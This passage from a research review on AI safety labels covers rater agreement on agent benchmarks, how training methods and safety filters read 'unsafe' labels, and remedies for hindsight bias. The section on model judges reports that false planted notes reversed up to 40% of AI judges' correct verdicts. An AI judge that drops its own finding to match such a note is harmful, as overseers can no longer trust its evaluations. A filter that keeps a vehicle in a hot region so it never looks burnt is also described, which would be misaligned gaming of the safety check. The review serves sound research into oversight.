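Oesterling and colleagues call the first pattern a misunderstanding of the task and the other two ambiguities in the safety policy. They also found differences between age and education groups, which they interpret as differences in values, though they acknowledge that ambiguity and values are hard to separate. A company has to choose what it wants a chatbot to do before it can decide whether changing the subject is an adequate response.

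The form may have contributed to the first pattern. The screen highlighted the chatbot's last reply, but as Aroyo and colleagues describe it, raters were asked whether "the conversation" contained harmful content. A rater who took that literally would have had good reason to count the user's words too.

This is some of the clearest evidence that safety raters answer different questions, but Oesterling and colleagues inferred the rules from the labels and did not ask the raters what they had been thinking. Judging the whole conversation also cannot explain most of the gap between experts and the majority, because it would make ordinary raters flag more conversations than the experts did, and they usually flagged fewer.

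### Agreement about AI agents

Researchers who test the safety of AI agents now often check how well their human raters agree, but several recent projects asked raters for different kinds of judgement. Raters for *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) read complete runs and judged whether the agent had stayed within the stated authority and safety limits. *LPS-Bench* (2026) supplied a safety criterion for each case. *AURA-Eval* (2026) asked about single actions, and *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025) had trained experts flag harmful steps. For *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), two people labelled the outputs of agents that operate phones, including 40 borderline cases.

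| Source | What raters judged | Raw agreement | Agreement corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ForesightSafety-SAGE* | A whole run, against general limits | 80.0% | – |
| *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* | One output, borderline cases | 85.0% | 0.75 |
| *AURA-Eval* | One action | 88.9% | 0.76 |
| *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* | Each step, with detailed guidelines | – | 0.82 |
| *LPS-Bench* | A whole run, against a criterion for that case | 97.2% | – |

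Raw agreement was lowest when raters applied general limits to a whole run and highest when they had a criterion for the particular case. This fits the idea that more specific questions increase agreement. But the projects used different agents, cases and raters, and the two raters for *LPS-Bench* were project members with experience in agent safety. *AURA-Eval* also dropped eight samples that were ambiguous or had more than one defensible label, which probably raised its agreement figures.

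Some of the highest agreement figures are hard to interpret because the labels are rare. In *AgentBoundary* (2026), raters agreed 98.6% of the time on whether an agent had misused a tool, but two raters who each flagged 1% of runs at random would agree about 98% of the time. The study's raters gave the same score for the risk of the agent's tool calls 91.5% of the time and for its helpfulness 49.6% of the time.

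Raters may also find it easier to say what harm an agent caused than what it did wrong. For *ATBench* (2026), three graduate students classified 50 unsafe runs. They agreed with the final labels 84.7% of the time on the real-world harm and equally often on the source of the risk, but only 67% of the time on how the agent had failed. The number of categories may explain some of this difference.

When raters have to say how an agent should respond, they also disagree about whether to intervene at all. In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two annotators chose between allowing, warning, sending for review and refusing, and agreed on 85.5% of 27,819 labels. Only 518 of their 4,032 disagreements were between warning and review. In the rest, at least one annotator chose to allow or refuse.

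### When a shared form is not enough

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies to messages about mental health. After a 90-minute session in which they practised and discussed their differences, they scored eight aspects of each reply from 1 to 5, using written descriptions of the scores. The intraclass correlation, which estimates the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies, was still only 0.09 to 0.30, depending on the aspect.

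Part of the reason may be that the replies were fairly similar. When every reply deserves roughly the same score, even small differences between raters account for most of the variation, much as kappa falls when few clips are unsafe. Across the types of risk, individual ratings differed from the median of the three by about half a point on average. But the psychiatrists also disagreed in systematic ways.

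The psychiatrists agreed least on how clearly the chatbot stated its limits. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, including 163 of the 170 that psychiatrist A gave a 4. In interviews, C explained that a reply earned a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A required only that the reply not claim to be therapy and that it suggest professional help. They applied these different standards even though they had the same form and the same training session.

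Jafari and colleagues conclude that these disagreements reflect different clinical philosophies, and that further training could resolve them only by making someone abandon a defensible view. That is plausible for disagreements about which standard a chatbot should meet. But A and C could probably agree on whether a particular reply contains the reminder and whether it recommends professional help. They would then disagree only about which of these matters, instead of scoring hundreds of replies differently for reasons the form did not record. Jafari and colleagues did not test this. They also couldn't measure how each psychiatrist's ratings change from day to day, because each psychiatrist rated every reply only once.

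Some of the disagreement came from how the experts pictured the patient. Psychiatrist B said that the same reply could help one patient and harm another, so rating it meant imagining who would receive it, "but I might imagine a different person than you do".

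## How do AI training and monitoring methods read an "unsafe" label?

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to clear old records out of a test database. At step 7 of a 12-step run, the agent selects the live database by mistake. It prepares the clean-up competently in steps 8 to 11, then deletes the live data in step 12. A rater labels the run unsafe, and a training algorithm must determine which steps to discourage.

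The simplest approach copies the label to all 12 steps. If only step 7 was a mistake, this mislabels the other 11, including the six before it. Which steps deserve the label depends on what the rater meant. If "unsafe" means present harm, only step 12 qualifies. If it means a breach of care, step 7 does, and perhaps step 11 too, since a competent operator might have checked the target before going ahead. No state before step 12 is doomed, because the agent could still have cancelled. If step 7 had instead scheduled a deletion that nobody could stop, every later state would be doomed.

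Asking the rater about step 7 alone solves only part of the problem. A rater who has seen the deletion at step 12 knows that the agent picked the live database, while one who stops reading at step 7 may see only two similar names. The deletion is good evidence of which database the agent selected, but not that the agent could have told the names apart. If people judge agents as the supervisors judged trainee doctors, the rater who knows about the deletion will judge the same choice more harshly.

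### Copying the label to every step

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) describes Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), which trains an agent to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its total cost under a limit. RLSF learns the costs from labels, assuming that each action in each state is inherently either safe, with a cost of 0, or unsafe, with a cost of 1. An evaluator watches the whole run, then labels shorter stretches of it, marking a stretch unsafe if it contains even one unsafe state.

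Under that rule, a stretch is safe only if all its steps are:

P(stretch is safe) = P(step 1 is safe) × P(step 2 is safe) × …

This product is hard to train on, because it shrinks towards zero in long stretches. Even if each step is 98% likely to be safe, the product for 200 steps is about 2%. RLSF therefore copies each stretch's label to all its steps and trains a classifier on the result. With enough labels, the classifier's estimate for a step is

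P(step is safe) = appearances in safe stretches / all appearances

RLSF treats a step as unsafe if fewer than half of the runs containing it are safe. This removes many of the errors that come from copying a run's label to each of its steps. If agents list a database's tables in 970 safe runs and 30 unsafe ones, the estimate is 0.97, and the step counts as safe. But a harmless step can still be treated as unsafe. If connecting to the live server is harmless in itself but appears in 25 safe runs and 40 unsafe ones, its estimate is about 0.38, and the agent learns to avoid connecting.

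Chirra and colleagues prove that these errors can make the learned costs too high but never too low, so an agent that keeps its learned costs within the limit also keeps its true costs within it. The proof assumes that the labels cover every state and that the evaluator catches every unsafe one. Raters who treat near misses as successes would break the second assumption. Suppose the agent selects the live database in 100 runs, but the clean-up happens to crash in 60 of them and the raters label those runs safe. The estimated probability that selecting the live database is safe is then 0.6, and RLSF counts the mistake as safe.

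The experiments do not show how often people would do this, because the labels came from a script with access to the true costs. On seven of 11 simulated tasks, the agent came within about 80% of the performance of the best agent trained on the true costs. In several tasks one label covered an entire run, but in the driving tasks each label covered a single step, because the untrained driver was so dangerous that every longer stretch would have been unsafe.

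Chirra and colleagues also used costs learned with one simulated robot to train another with a different body. The second robot did about as well as one trained on the true costs. That makes sense if a label describes a place, such as a hazard that any robot should avoid. Transferring costs this way would not work if a label means expected harm, because a scene that is safe with one driver can be unsafe with another.

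*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) presents PreSa, a method that does not use costs. PreSa makes an agent more likely to act as it did in stretches labelled safe and less likely to act as it did in stretches labelled unsafe. It also uses people's preferences between stretches to teach the agent its task. The tests included real human feedback on simulated driving, and PreSa produced a higher share of safe behaviour than rival methods that learned from the same kind of feedback. But PreSa applies each label to everything the agent did in the stretch. If the whole database run were labelled unsafe as a single stretch, PreSa would discourage all 12 steps, except where other runs counteract this.

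### Dividing the blame between steps

Low and Kumar (2025), in *TRACES*, try to locate the steps responsible for an unsafe run. Their method, TraCeS, learns from runs of different lengths, each with one label, and estimates the probability that a run is safe up to each point. A step's score is

score of step t = P(run is safe up to step t) / P(run is safe up to step t − 1)

A score of 1 means the step did not make the run less safe, and a score near zero means it caused most of the loss of safety.

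In the database run, the result depends on how raters label runs that stop early. If they call a run unsafe only once the data is gone, the estimate might stay at 0.95 through step 11 and fall to 0.02 at step 12, so the failure is attributed to step 12. If they call it unsafe as soon as the agent has selected the live database, the estimate falls at step 7. If raters label only finished runs, the algorithm has to compare runs to infer which step caused the failure, and it may be unable to separate two steps that always occur together.

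Low and Kumar's labels also came from a script, which marked a run unsafe once the agent had committed more than 25 violations. TraCeS had to infer both the violations and the limit, whereas RLSF is given the limit. Agents trained with TraCeS still stayed within the limit on average in all 12 simulated tasks.

The blame usually peaked in the five steps after the total passed 25, with smaller peaks at other violations. That makes sense if the label means "over the limit". But the violation that broke the limit was no worse than the first, so a rater who meant that the agent had repeatedly breached a standard of care would want the algorithm to discourage every violation equally.

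TraCeS also assumes that no score is above 1, so a run can become less safe but never safer. Low and Kumar argue that in most safety-critical settings later actions can't undo an unsafe one. This is true of a crash or a deleted database with no backup, but not of expected harm. A rater might label a clip unsafe if it ends with a car sliding towards a barrier, then label a longer clip safe because the driver recovers. To raise the chance of being safe from 0.2 to 0.9, the recovery would need a score of 4.5. Since TraCeS can't assign a score above 1, it has to either understate the danger of the slide or keep the run's estimated safety low after the recovery.

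### Labelling an action in a state

A rater can avoid the problem of dividing up blame by labelling each action separately. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2023) uses these labels in an algorithm called SABRE. The paper's example is a robot vacuum cleaner that should not roll off a staircase, run over electrical cords or suck up its owner's belongings. Between cleaning sessions, the robot can request a label for whether an action would be safe in a state it has already encountered.

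SABRE starts with a set of candidate rules for what is safe and discards any that contradict a label. During training, the robot takes only actions that all the remaining rules call safe. To learn more, it seeks out states where the rules disagree and asks about them. Bennett and colleagues prove that the robot never takes an unsafe action during training, provided that three assumptions hold:

- One of the candidate rules is exactly right.
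- Every label agrees with that rule.
- The robot already knows one policy that is always safe, such as standing still.

A single wrong label can therefore do lasting damage. Suppose the candidate rules are speed limits near the stairs, and the true limit is 0.5 m/s. The owner says 0.7 m/s is safe, picturing a robot that brakes sharply. SABRE discards every rule with a limit below 0.7 m/s, including the true one, and then treats 0.6 m/s as certainly safe. If another member of the household says 0.7 m/s is unsafe, no rule fits both labels. The two people may agree about the stairs but assume different policies, which SABRE cannot represent.

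The third assumption also restricts what a label can mean. A vacuum cleaner can nearly always stand still, but a car travelling at 54 km/h, 15 m from a stopped truck, has no safe action left if it can't steer around it. For SABRE's guarantee to hold, raters must have given an "unsafe" label to the earlier actions that led the car there. A rater who flags only actions that cause immediate harm would approve all of those earlier actions, even though they leave the car unable to avoid a crash.

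For the database run, SABRE's question is closer to what a developer wants to know, because the rater can mark step 7 unsafe and the other steps safe. But the rater still has to decide whether selecting the live database is unsafe in itself or only if the agent doesn't check it later.

### Labelling only the failures people can see

Raters may not need to predict anything if a computer can do it for them. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, ask people only whether an image shows a failure, such as sweets spilled on a table. An algorithm then works out in which earlier states failure was already unavoidable.

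It does this with a world model, a neural network that learns from recordings to predict how a scene will change after each action. The network summarizes each image as a list of numbers, called a latent state. A classifier trained on the human labels predicts whether a latent state shows a failure. The algorithm uses the classifier's output as the margin in the earlier equation for doomed states, and simulates futures with the world model instead of trying them out. The resulting safety filter monitors another controller and takes over when that controller's next action would bring the robot too close to a doomed state.

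Nakamura and colleagues first tested this on a simulated car avoiding one obstacle, where they could calculate the correct answer. The filter received only images and the car's heading, but it classified about 97.6% of states correctly, compared with 98.0% for a version given the car's exact position. In 250 trials from starting points where a collision was avoidable, the filter prevented a collision in 240 and the version given the exact position did so in 246.

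In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. In one 28-step recording, the classifier detected a failure only at step 28, when the blocks had fallen, while the computed value function marked the state as doomed at step 14, when they began to tip. The arm knocked over a red block in 36% of 50 trials without the filter and 20% with it, and the share of successful lifts rose from 64% to 80%.

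For a test on a real robot, the researchers labelled images from 1,300 recordings of an arm handling an open bag of Skittles. When the filter supervised a badly trained controller, it reduced the number of runs with a spill by 63.6%, with 15 runs in each condition. Some spills still happened, but in all but one of those runs the arm spilled less than 5% of the candy.

This method gives raters the easiest of the four questions and assumes they answer only that one. The calculation adds an allowance for what happens next, so the result is wrong if raters have already included one. In the braking example, a car at 54 km/h needs 16.1 m to stop. If raters mark only collisions, the algorithm should find that the car is doomed when it is closer to the truck than that. Suppose they instead mark every frame within 16.1 m of the truck because they know a car at this speed couldn't stop. A still frame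 doesn't show speed, so the algorithm learns that being within 16.1 m is itself a failure. It then counts the braking distance a second time, adding another 16.1 m, and takes over about 32 m from the truck.

The calculation also assumes the best possible behaviour from each state onward. This assumption suits a filter, which takes control itself, better than a passive monitor, which only raises an alarm and leaves the original driver in control.

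People can also label every visible failure correctly and still miss the harm. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) describes a test in which a simulated vehicle overheats in a hot region but looks burnt in ordinary images only after it leaves. An infrared camera shows the heat immediately. The test examines whether filters trained on ordinary images learn to prevent overheating or only to prevent the vehicle from looking burnt. In principle, a filter could keep the vehicle from looking burnt by keeping it in the hot region. There is a similar risk with an agent's log if the deletion becomes visible only when somebody next queries the database.

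*AnySafe* (2025) lets a user choose what counts as a failure while the robot is running, instead of fixing it before training. The user supplies an image of the situation to avoid, and the system labels the current scene unsafe if its similarity to that image exceeds a threshold.

### Abrupt boundaries

A yes-or-no label does not show how close a safe image is to failure. A margin in metres falls steadily as a car approaches a truck, but a classifier trained on labels tends to give every safe state nearly the same high score, with a sharp drop at the boundary. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) shows that this makes actions hard to compare. Most look equally safe until the last moment, so a filter can't pick a slightly safer one and has to take over completely.

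They prove a bound on how abruptly the value function can change:

steepness of the value function ≤ constant × steepness of the margin function

Steepness is the largest change in the output for a given change in the state, and the constant depends on the system and on how much weight later moments get. A smooth margin therefore guarantees a smooth value function, under mild conditions. To get a smooth margin, the researchers penalized sharp changes during training while using the same yes-or-no labels. In a simulated driving task, the largest jump from one moment to the next fell by 86%.

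They then ran the Skittles task on a real arm, with 60 trials for each filter. Every filter prevented all spills. With the older type, which switches control completely, the arm completed the task in only 38% of trials because it often stalled without lifting the bag. With the new filter, it completed the task in 80%. A version without the smoothing reached only 38%, which suggests that the improvement depended on the smoothing.

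The raters, however, said only whether each image showed a failure, and the training procedure filled in the numbers between. The filter can therefore score one unspilled bag as closer to failure than another without any person having made that judgement. The researchers chose yes-or-no labels because people find it much harder to put a number on how close a robot is to failing.

### Wrong world models

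Correct labels can still lead to wrong conclusions if the world model is wrong. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy trained one model of the car using recordings that contained no right turns. Although every image was labelled correctly, the filter then marked states as unsafe whenever the car would have had to turn right to avoid the obstacle. A supervisor who underestimates how sharply a robot can turn makes the same kind of mistake.

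Errors in the other direction are more dangerous. Seo and colleagues found that filters can be too optimistic about unfamiliar situations and so allow even kinds of failure that appear in their training data. Their remedy treats a situation as unsafe when several predictions of what will happen next disagree. But the predictions can agree and all be wrong. Cao and Bansal showed this with a simulated car that entered a slippery zone and began moving 1.5 times as fast as in training. The predictions continued to agree, and the car crashed.

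Cao and Bansal's filter compares each prediction with what the cameras show a moment later. When the two differ, the filter considers a range of states around the next prediction and acts on the worst of them. They tested it in 480 runs on a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When the camera images arrived late, it rescued twice as many would-be misses as the best rival filter. In simulation, the added caution left more tasks unfinished when the world model was badly wrong.

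These follow-ups concern prediction, the step that the method moves from the rater to the computer. A person who labels a tilting block as bound to fall relies on an informal model of how blocks fall, and the computer relies on a learned one. Either model can be wrong, but developers can test the computer's predictions against later images.

### What raters of AI agents could see

The labels in the agent data sets described earlier suit different methods. In a case like the database run, the raters for *ForesightSafety-SAGE* and *LPS-Bench* would have known about the deletion, because they judged complete runs. They also had a written standard, so their "unsafe" label is probably closest to a breach of care, but it doesn't identify the step where the breach occurred. An algorithm that copied the label to every step would assume that each step was unsafe, which the raters didn't say.

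The labels on single actions or steps in *AURA-Eval* and *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* are closer to what SABRE needs. But a rater who labels one step may already know about later ones. In RLSF, for example, the evaluator labels short stretches after watching the whole run.

*ATBench* separates more of the parts of an "unsafe" label, because its raters could record the deletion as the harm and the choice of database as the failure. The judgement about the failure matters most for training, but its raters agreed on that judgement least.

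The agreement figures for these data sets do not show whether endings affect the labels. Two raters who see the deletion may agree that step 7 was reckless, while two who read only the first seven steps may agree that it was reasonable, and agreement would be perfect within each pair. The experiments on doctors, jurors and students make it plausible that outcomes also affect how raters label agents' logs, but the size of the effect could be quite different when the log records everything the agent knew.

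### When another model does the judging

Developers often use language models to label behaviour, because agents produce more and longer runs than people can read. Some instructions for these model judges are specific. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) gives a model a short sequence of robot images and a named constraint, such as not touching or toppling a particular object, and asks only whether the robot violated it. Touching other objects doesn't count unless it disturbs the protected one. An "unsafe" label under these instructions almost certainly means present harm.

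Even a clear question doesn't protect a judge from irrelevant information. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (November 2026), Brown, Pahwa and colleagues tested agentic judges, which could run code, inspect files and query databases as well as read a log. They used four models and five data sets, and asked each judge whether an agent had completed its task. Each judge assessed each run three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then added a false statement that an expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite conclusion, and repeated the process.

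The note reversed up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the model and data set. In one case, an agent had moved 200 rows to a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived and scored the work 0.99. After reading that an expert had found the work incomplete, the judge again confirmed the 200 rows but lowered the score to 0.70. In between 67% and 75% of the harmful reversals by the two Claude models, the judge likewise reached the right conclusion and then changed its verdict to match the note.

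In four of the five data sets, notes that falsely reported failure misled judges more than notes that falsely reported success. A false alarm from an earlier screening tool could therefore lead a judge that labels runs for training to discourage good behaviour. Even a casual remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the run reversed about one in ten correct verdicts.

Further investigation did not reliably help. The Claude judges were more likely to make a harmful reversal in cases they investigated for longer, while the other two models were less likely to. The Claude result may be partly because harder cases take longer and leave more room for doubt. Similarly, in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people who researched an AI system's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

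Warnings worked better on one of these judges than on the jurors in the drawbridge case. When Brown and colleagues told the judge that earlier reviews or stated outcomes might be unreliable and that it should reach its own conclusion, harmful reversals fell from 18% to 5%. But the notes had also corrected 30% of the judge's wrong verdicts, and with the warning they corrected only 12%. About a third of such corrections came from the judge investigating better, so a judge that ignored every earlier review would lose that benefit. The researchers also wrote the warning knowing what kind of note they would use, which probably made it more effective. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found that neither a warning about earlier scores nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the scores' influence for the model and task tested.

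An earlier verdict is different from an outcome. The false note contained no evidence about the agent's work, whereas a deleted database is strong evidence that something went wrong. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) comes closest to testing the effect of outcomes. It gave a model written rules and several past cases, then varied the facts and the recorded outcomes of those cases separately. This can measure how much a wrong recorded outcome changes the model's decision, but the outcome comes from a past case, not the one the model is deciding.

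None of these experiments gave a model judge the same run with different endings, so they don't show whether model judges have outcome bias. Brown and colleagues also asked about success rather than safety. A judge could disregard a false note about the database run and still label step 7 unsafe only because of what happens in step 12.

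## How can the hidden assumptions be separated from the judgement?

Even with thousands of old labels, a company often can't work out what its raters had in mind, because a strict rater who expects good driving and a lenient rater who expects bad driving can agree on every clip. For example, suppose a weak driver's odds of crashing (the chance of a crash divided by the chance of no crash) are always ten times a competent driver's. The two raters will then flag the same clips if the lenient one tolerates odds ten times as high as the strict one does.

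| Clip | Risk with a competent driver | Risk with a weak driver |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 9% |
| B | 5% | 34% |
| C | 20% | 71% |

The strict rater pictures the competent driver and flags any risk above 3%, while the lenient rater pictures the weak driver and flags only risks above about 24%. Both flag B and C but not A. They would also agree on any other clip, because the odds at 24% are about ten times the odds at 3%. In the logistic formula for yes-or-no labels, this is like adding the same amount to the rater's standard, c, and to every score, which leaves the predicted labels unchanged.

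Which rater the company has matters once the car changes. If the company installs a competent controller and tells both raters about it, the strict one will still flag B and C, while the lenient one will flag nothing.

The company can sometimes use old labels to tell the two raters apart if the labels include scenes where the driver's skill makes little difference. But it must know how much skill matters in each scene and assume that each rater has one fixed standard.

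### What behaviour alone cannot reveal

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version of this problem. It models a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, π = p(R).

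For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the person wants. A rater's labels are therefore consistent with wanting safe roads, wanting crashes or wanting nothing at all. Without further assumptions, an AI system that tries to serve the person can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

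When several explanations fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and find that the rule isn't enough to separate the assumptions from the judgement. Some absurd explanations, such as that the rater only wants to give exactly these labels, are about as short as any explanation can be. Every sensible explanation can also be reversed, so that the rater wants the opposite and acts against their own wishes, with hardly any extra code.

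The length of a program depends on the programming language, so the proofs cover only "reasonable" languages, in which a few basic operations are short to write. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, but they support this mostly with qualitative arguments. They point out that a full account of human bias would have to explain why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This shows that the sensible explanation is complex, but not that a shorter one exists, since human behaviour is itself complex.

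The theorem also applies to an observer who assumes nothing, whereas a labelling project can reasonably assume a good deal. Assuming that people generally dislike crashes is enough to rule out the mirror image. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because observation alone can't establish them, and they think people rely on shared ones whenever they judge each other's motives. A company that asks its raters what they were assuming makes a normative assumption too, that people answer the question they are asked.

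Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, show what becomes possible if the company knows what its raters believe. They discuss an early experiment in which people watched a video of a simulated robot hand and sometimes thought it was grasping a ball when it was only in front of it. Their praise taught the robot the wrong behaviour. A developer who knew what they believed could have credited the praise to grasping. In this theory, a rater's score for a clip is

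score = sum over features of [how strongly the rater believes the feature is present × how much the rater values it]

An algorithm can infer how strongly raters dislike different things if it knows what they believe is happening in enough clips, and if those clips vary in the right way. Suppose raters dislike both hard braking and driving close to pedestrians. If they believe every clip shows equal amounts of the two, the algorithm can infer only the sum of the two dislikes from their scores. A clip of hard braking on an empty road would let it separate them. If the two always occurred together in equal amounts in reality too, the algorithm would need only the sum.

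Lang and Forré did not test any of this on people, and they accept that nobody can specify a rater's beliefs exactly. They prove that an approximate model of those beliefs can be good enough if it can represent everything the true model could, and they tentatively suggest building one from a large AI model. A company that is still collecting labels can take a more direct approach by controlling what raters know and asking for their assumptions separately.

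### Reducing the effect of a known outcome

Kneer and Skoczen used the story of Ms Russel's strawberry farm to test three remedies for outcome effects. In one experiment, 175 people estimated the probability of a flood before reading the ending and answered all the questions again afterwards. In another, some of the 321 participants read both possible endings before learning which one had happened. In the third, mentioned earlier, 169 people read an expert's estimate of 5%. The table shows how much harsher the ratings were after a flood, in standard deviations.

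| What participants judged | No remedy | Estimated first | Read both endings | Told the expert's 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective probability | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.29 (not significant) | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Subjective probability | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.22 (not significant) | 0.25 (not significant) |
| Negligence | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.12 (not significant) | 0.28 (not significant) |
| Blame | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
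| Punishment | 1.18 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.63 |

Kneer and Skoczen conclude that the expert's figure worked best. Its advantage was clearest for the objective probability, the number the expert supplied. For negligence and punishment, reading both endings left a smaller gap than the expert's figure did. With samples of this size, each value in the table has a margin of error of about 0.3, so the table isn't enough to rank these two remedies firmly.

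Estimating first was the weakest of the three and did not reduce the gap by a statistically significant amount for any of the ratings. Reading both endings significantly reduced the gap for subjective probability, negligence and punishment, but not for objective probability or blame. The experiment with both endings had its own comparison group, in which the gaps for blame and punishment were 0.94 and 1.22, somewhat larger than in the first column.

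The results were similar when Kneer and Skoczen repeated the experiments with the man who speeds through an intersection. Reading both endings left no significant gap in blame, probability or negligence. With the expert's figure, the gaps were 0.40 for blame and 1.12 for punishment, compared with 0.52 and 1.45 without a remedy. Estimating first reduced the gaps in probability and negligence more than it had in the flood story, but it did not reduce the gap in blame.

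A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean more accurate ratings. Reading about a flood that didn't happen may make raters think it was more likely, which would narrow the gap by making them rate the lucky farmer more harshly.

The expert's figure works by giving people an estimate of the risk, so it is no use when the company wants the raters to make that estimate themselves. It is useful when a reviewer has to judge conduct, because everyone can then ask whether skipping the flood barriers was reasonable at a 5% risk. If the expert is wrong, the raters will probably all be wrong too, and their agreement will make the estimate look reliable. Kneer and Skoczen warn courts to take great care with such expert testimony because it has so much influence.

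Asking people for an estimate before they learn the outcome is more useful for collecting labels than for correcting them. Participants' first estimates can't contain hindsight bias, and they did not differ significantly between the two groups. The outcome affected only the second set of answers. A company can often keep the first answer, whereas a court needs a verdict from people who already know what happened.

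When raters must know the outcome, asking them to explain how things could have gone differently seems to help. In their review *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs say this strategy, called "consider the opposite", is consistently effective. In one experiment they describe, physicians learned the correct diagnosis in a case and then judged how likely it had seemed. Those who had to give a reason for each competing diagnosis showed less hindsight bias, but still showed some. This strategy requires more effort from people than the judge's warning to the drawbridge jurors, which had almost no effect.

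The strategy can backfire if people have to list too many alternatives. When they struggle to think of a tenth way a drive could have ended safely, they may take the difficulty as a sign that a safe ending was unlikely. Roese and Vohs recommend asking for no more than two or three.

### Releasing information in stages

Forensic scientists also have to keep what they know about a case from affecting what they see in the evidence. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a systematic review that found confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines. It also describes an experiment in which fingerprint examiners tended to abandon their own earlier decision that two prints matched when the context suggested the match was a mistake.

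Irrelevant information can even change how things look. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants compared a perpetrator's face with three possible matches. The researchers chose one match at random and said he or she had committed similar crimes before. Participants thought that face looked more like the perpetrator's and picked it more often. A rater who knows that a drive ended in a crash may likewise see a gap between two cars as narrower than it was.

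One response is linear sequential unmasking, a procedure in which examiners study the evidence before they learn anything about a suspect. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI's laboratory moved towards this approach partly because it had mistakenly identified a man named Mayfield, an error in which circular reasoning played a role. An expanded version also sets the order in which examiners see the remaining information. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, they should start with the information that is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. A handwriting expert, for example, studies the disputed document before seeing any of the suspect's writing.

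The examiner also has to commit to the first analysis. In the procedure described in *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making*, examiners record the distinctive features of a trace before they see the material they will compare it with. After that, they can make only restricted changes, and they document any they make. The fingerprint service described in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* shows examiners a print from the database only after they have analysed the mark from the crime scene. The service is also considering hiding the computer's similarity scores and shuffling the list of candidates.

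For a driving clip, the order might be:

1. The video up to a fixed point before the outcome, with the car's speed.
2. A description of the driver or controller.
3. What other reviewers or automatic alarms concluded, if raters need it at all.
4. The outcome.

The rater answers after each stage, and the software saves every version of the answer. For an AI agent's log, the software would hide everything after the step in question.

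Forensic examiners can ignore a suspect's criminal record because it has no bearing on whether two fingerprints match. The outcome of a drive, however, can be evidence; for example, a crash may suggest there was ice on the bend. A company should therefore keep the later answers as well as the first. The first answer is better for judging whether the driver acted reasonably, based on what the video shows, and the last may be better for deciding whether to inspect the road.

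The difference between a rater's first and last answers also shows how much the outcome mattered to that rater. This difference probably understates the outcome's effect, because people tend to repeat their earlier answers, as they did in Baron and Hershey's experiment. To measure the effect properly, a company needs separate groups of raters.

Staging has practical limits. *Decision-making at the crime scene* says it is still unclear how investigators could use the method at an actual crime scene. Someone sent to review a crash already knows it happened. Raters can also guess that a clip ends in a crash if every clip in the batch comes from a crash database, so the batch should include clips of ordinary drives, cut off at similar moments. Hiding the ending also doesn't reduce the propensity effect, in which a clip that stops just before impact makes a crash seem certain.

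The face-matching experiment shows that background information changes judgements, but it did not test whether releasing it in stages improves them. For safety labels, the best argument for releasing information in stages is that an outcome the rater hasn't seen can't influence the answer.

### Changing what raters think they are comparing

Hiding the outcome doesn't tell raters which question to answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways of getting people to compare clips as a training algorithm assumes they do. Using the delivery game described earlier, the researchers tried to get one group to judge by partial return (the rewards inside the clip) and another by regret (how far the driving fell short of the best possible).

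In the first experiment, 39 people saw each clip's partial return, 43 saw its regret, and 42 saw neither. The researchers did not tell people to use the numbers, but the choices of both groups that saw one moved clearly towards it. The experiment is mainly a proof of concept, because a company that could calculate every clip's regret would hardly need raters.

The second experiment used training instead. Each group of ten learned to calculate one of the two quantities, practised with feedback, and then compared 50 pairs of clips without seeing any numbers. Again, both groups' judgements shifted clearly towards the quantity they had learned.

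The training didn't always carry over to a new task. In a follow-up, people learned in the delivery game and then judged clips of a spaceship in a game with different rewards. Those who had learned partial return kept using it, but those who had learned regret followed the regret model no better than untrained people did. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game tired people. This group reported more trouble focusing and applying what they had learned. There was also less room for improvement, because untrained people already tended to judge by regret.

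The third method was to change only the question, with nine people in each group:

- The comparison group answered "Which path do you prefer?"
- The partial-return group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- The regret group answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

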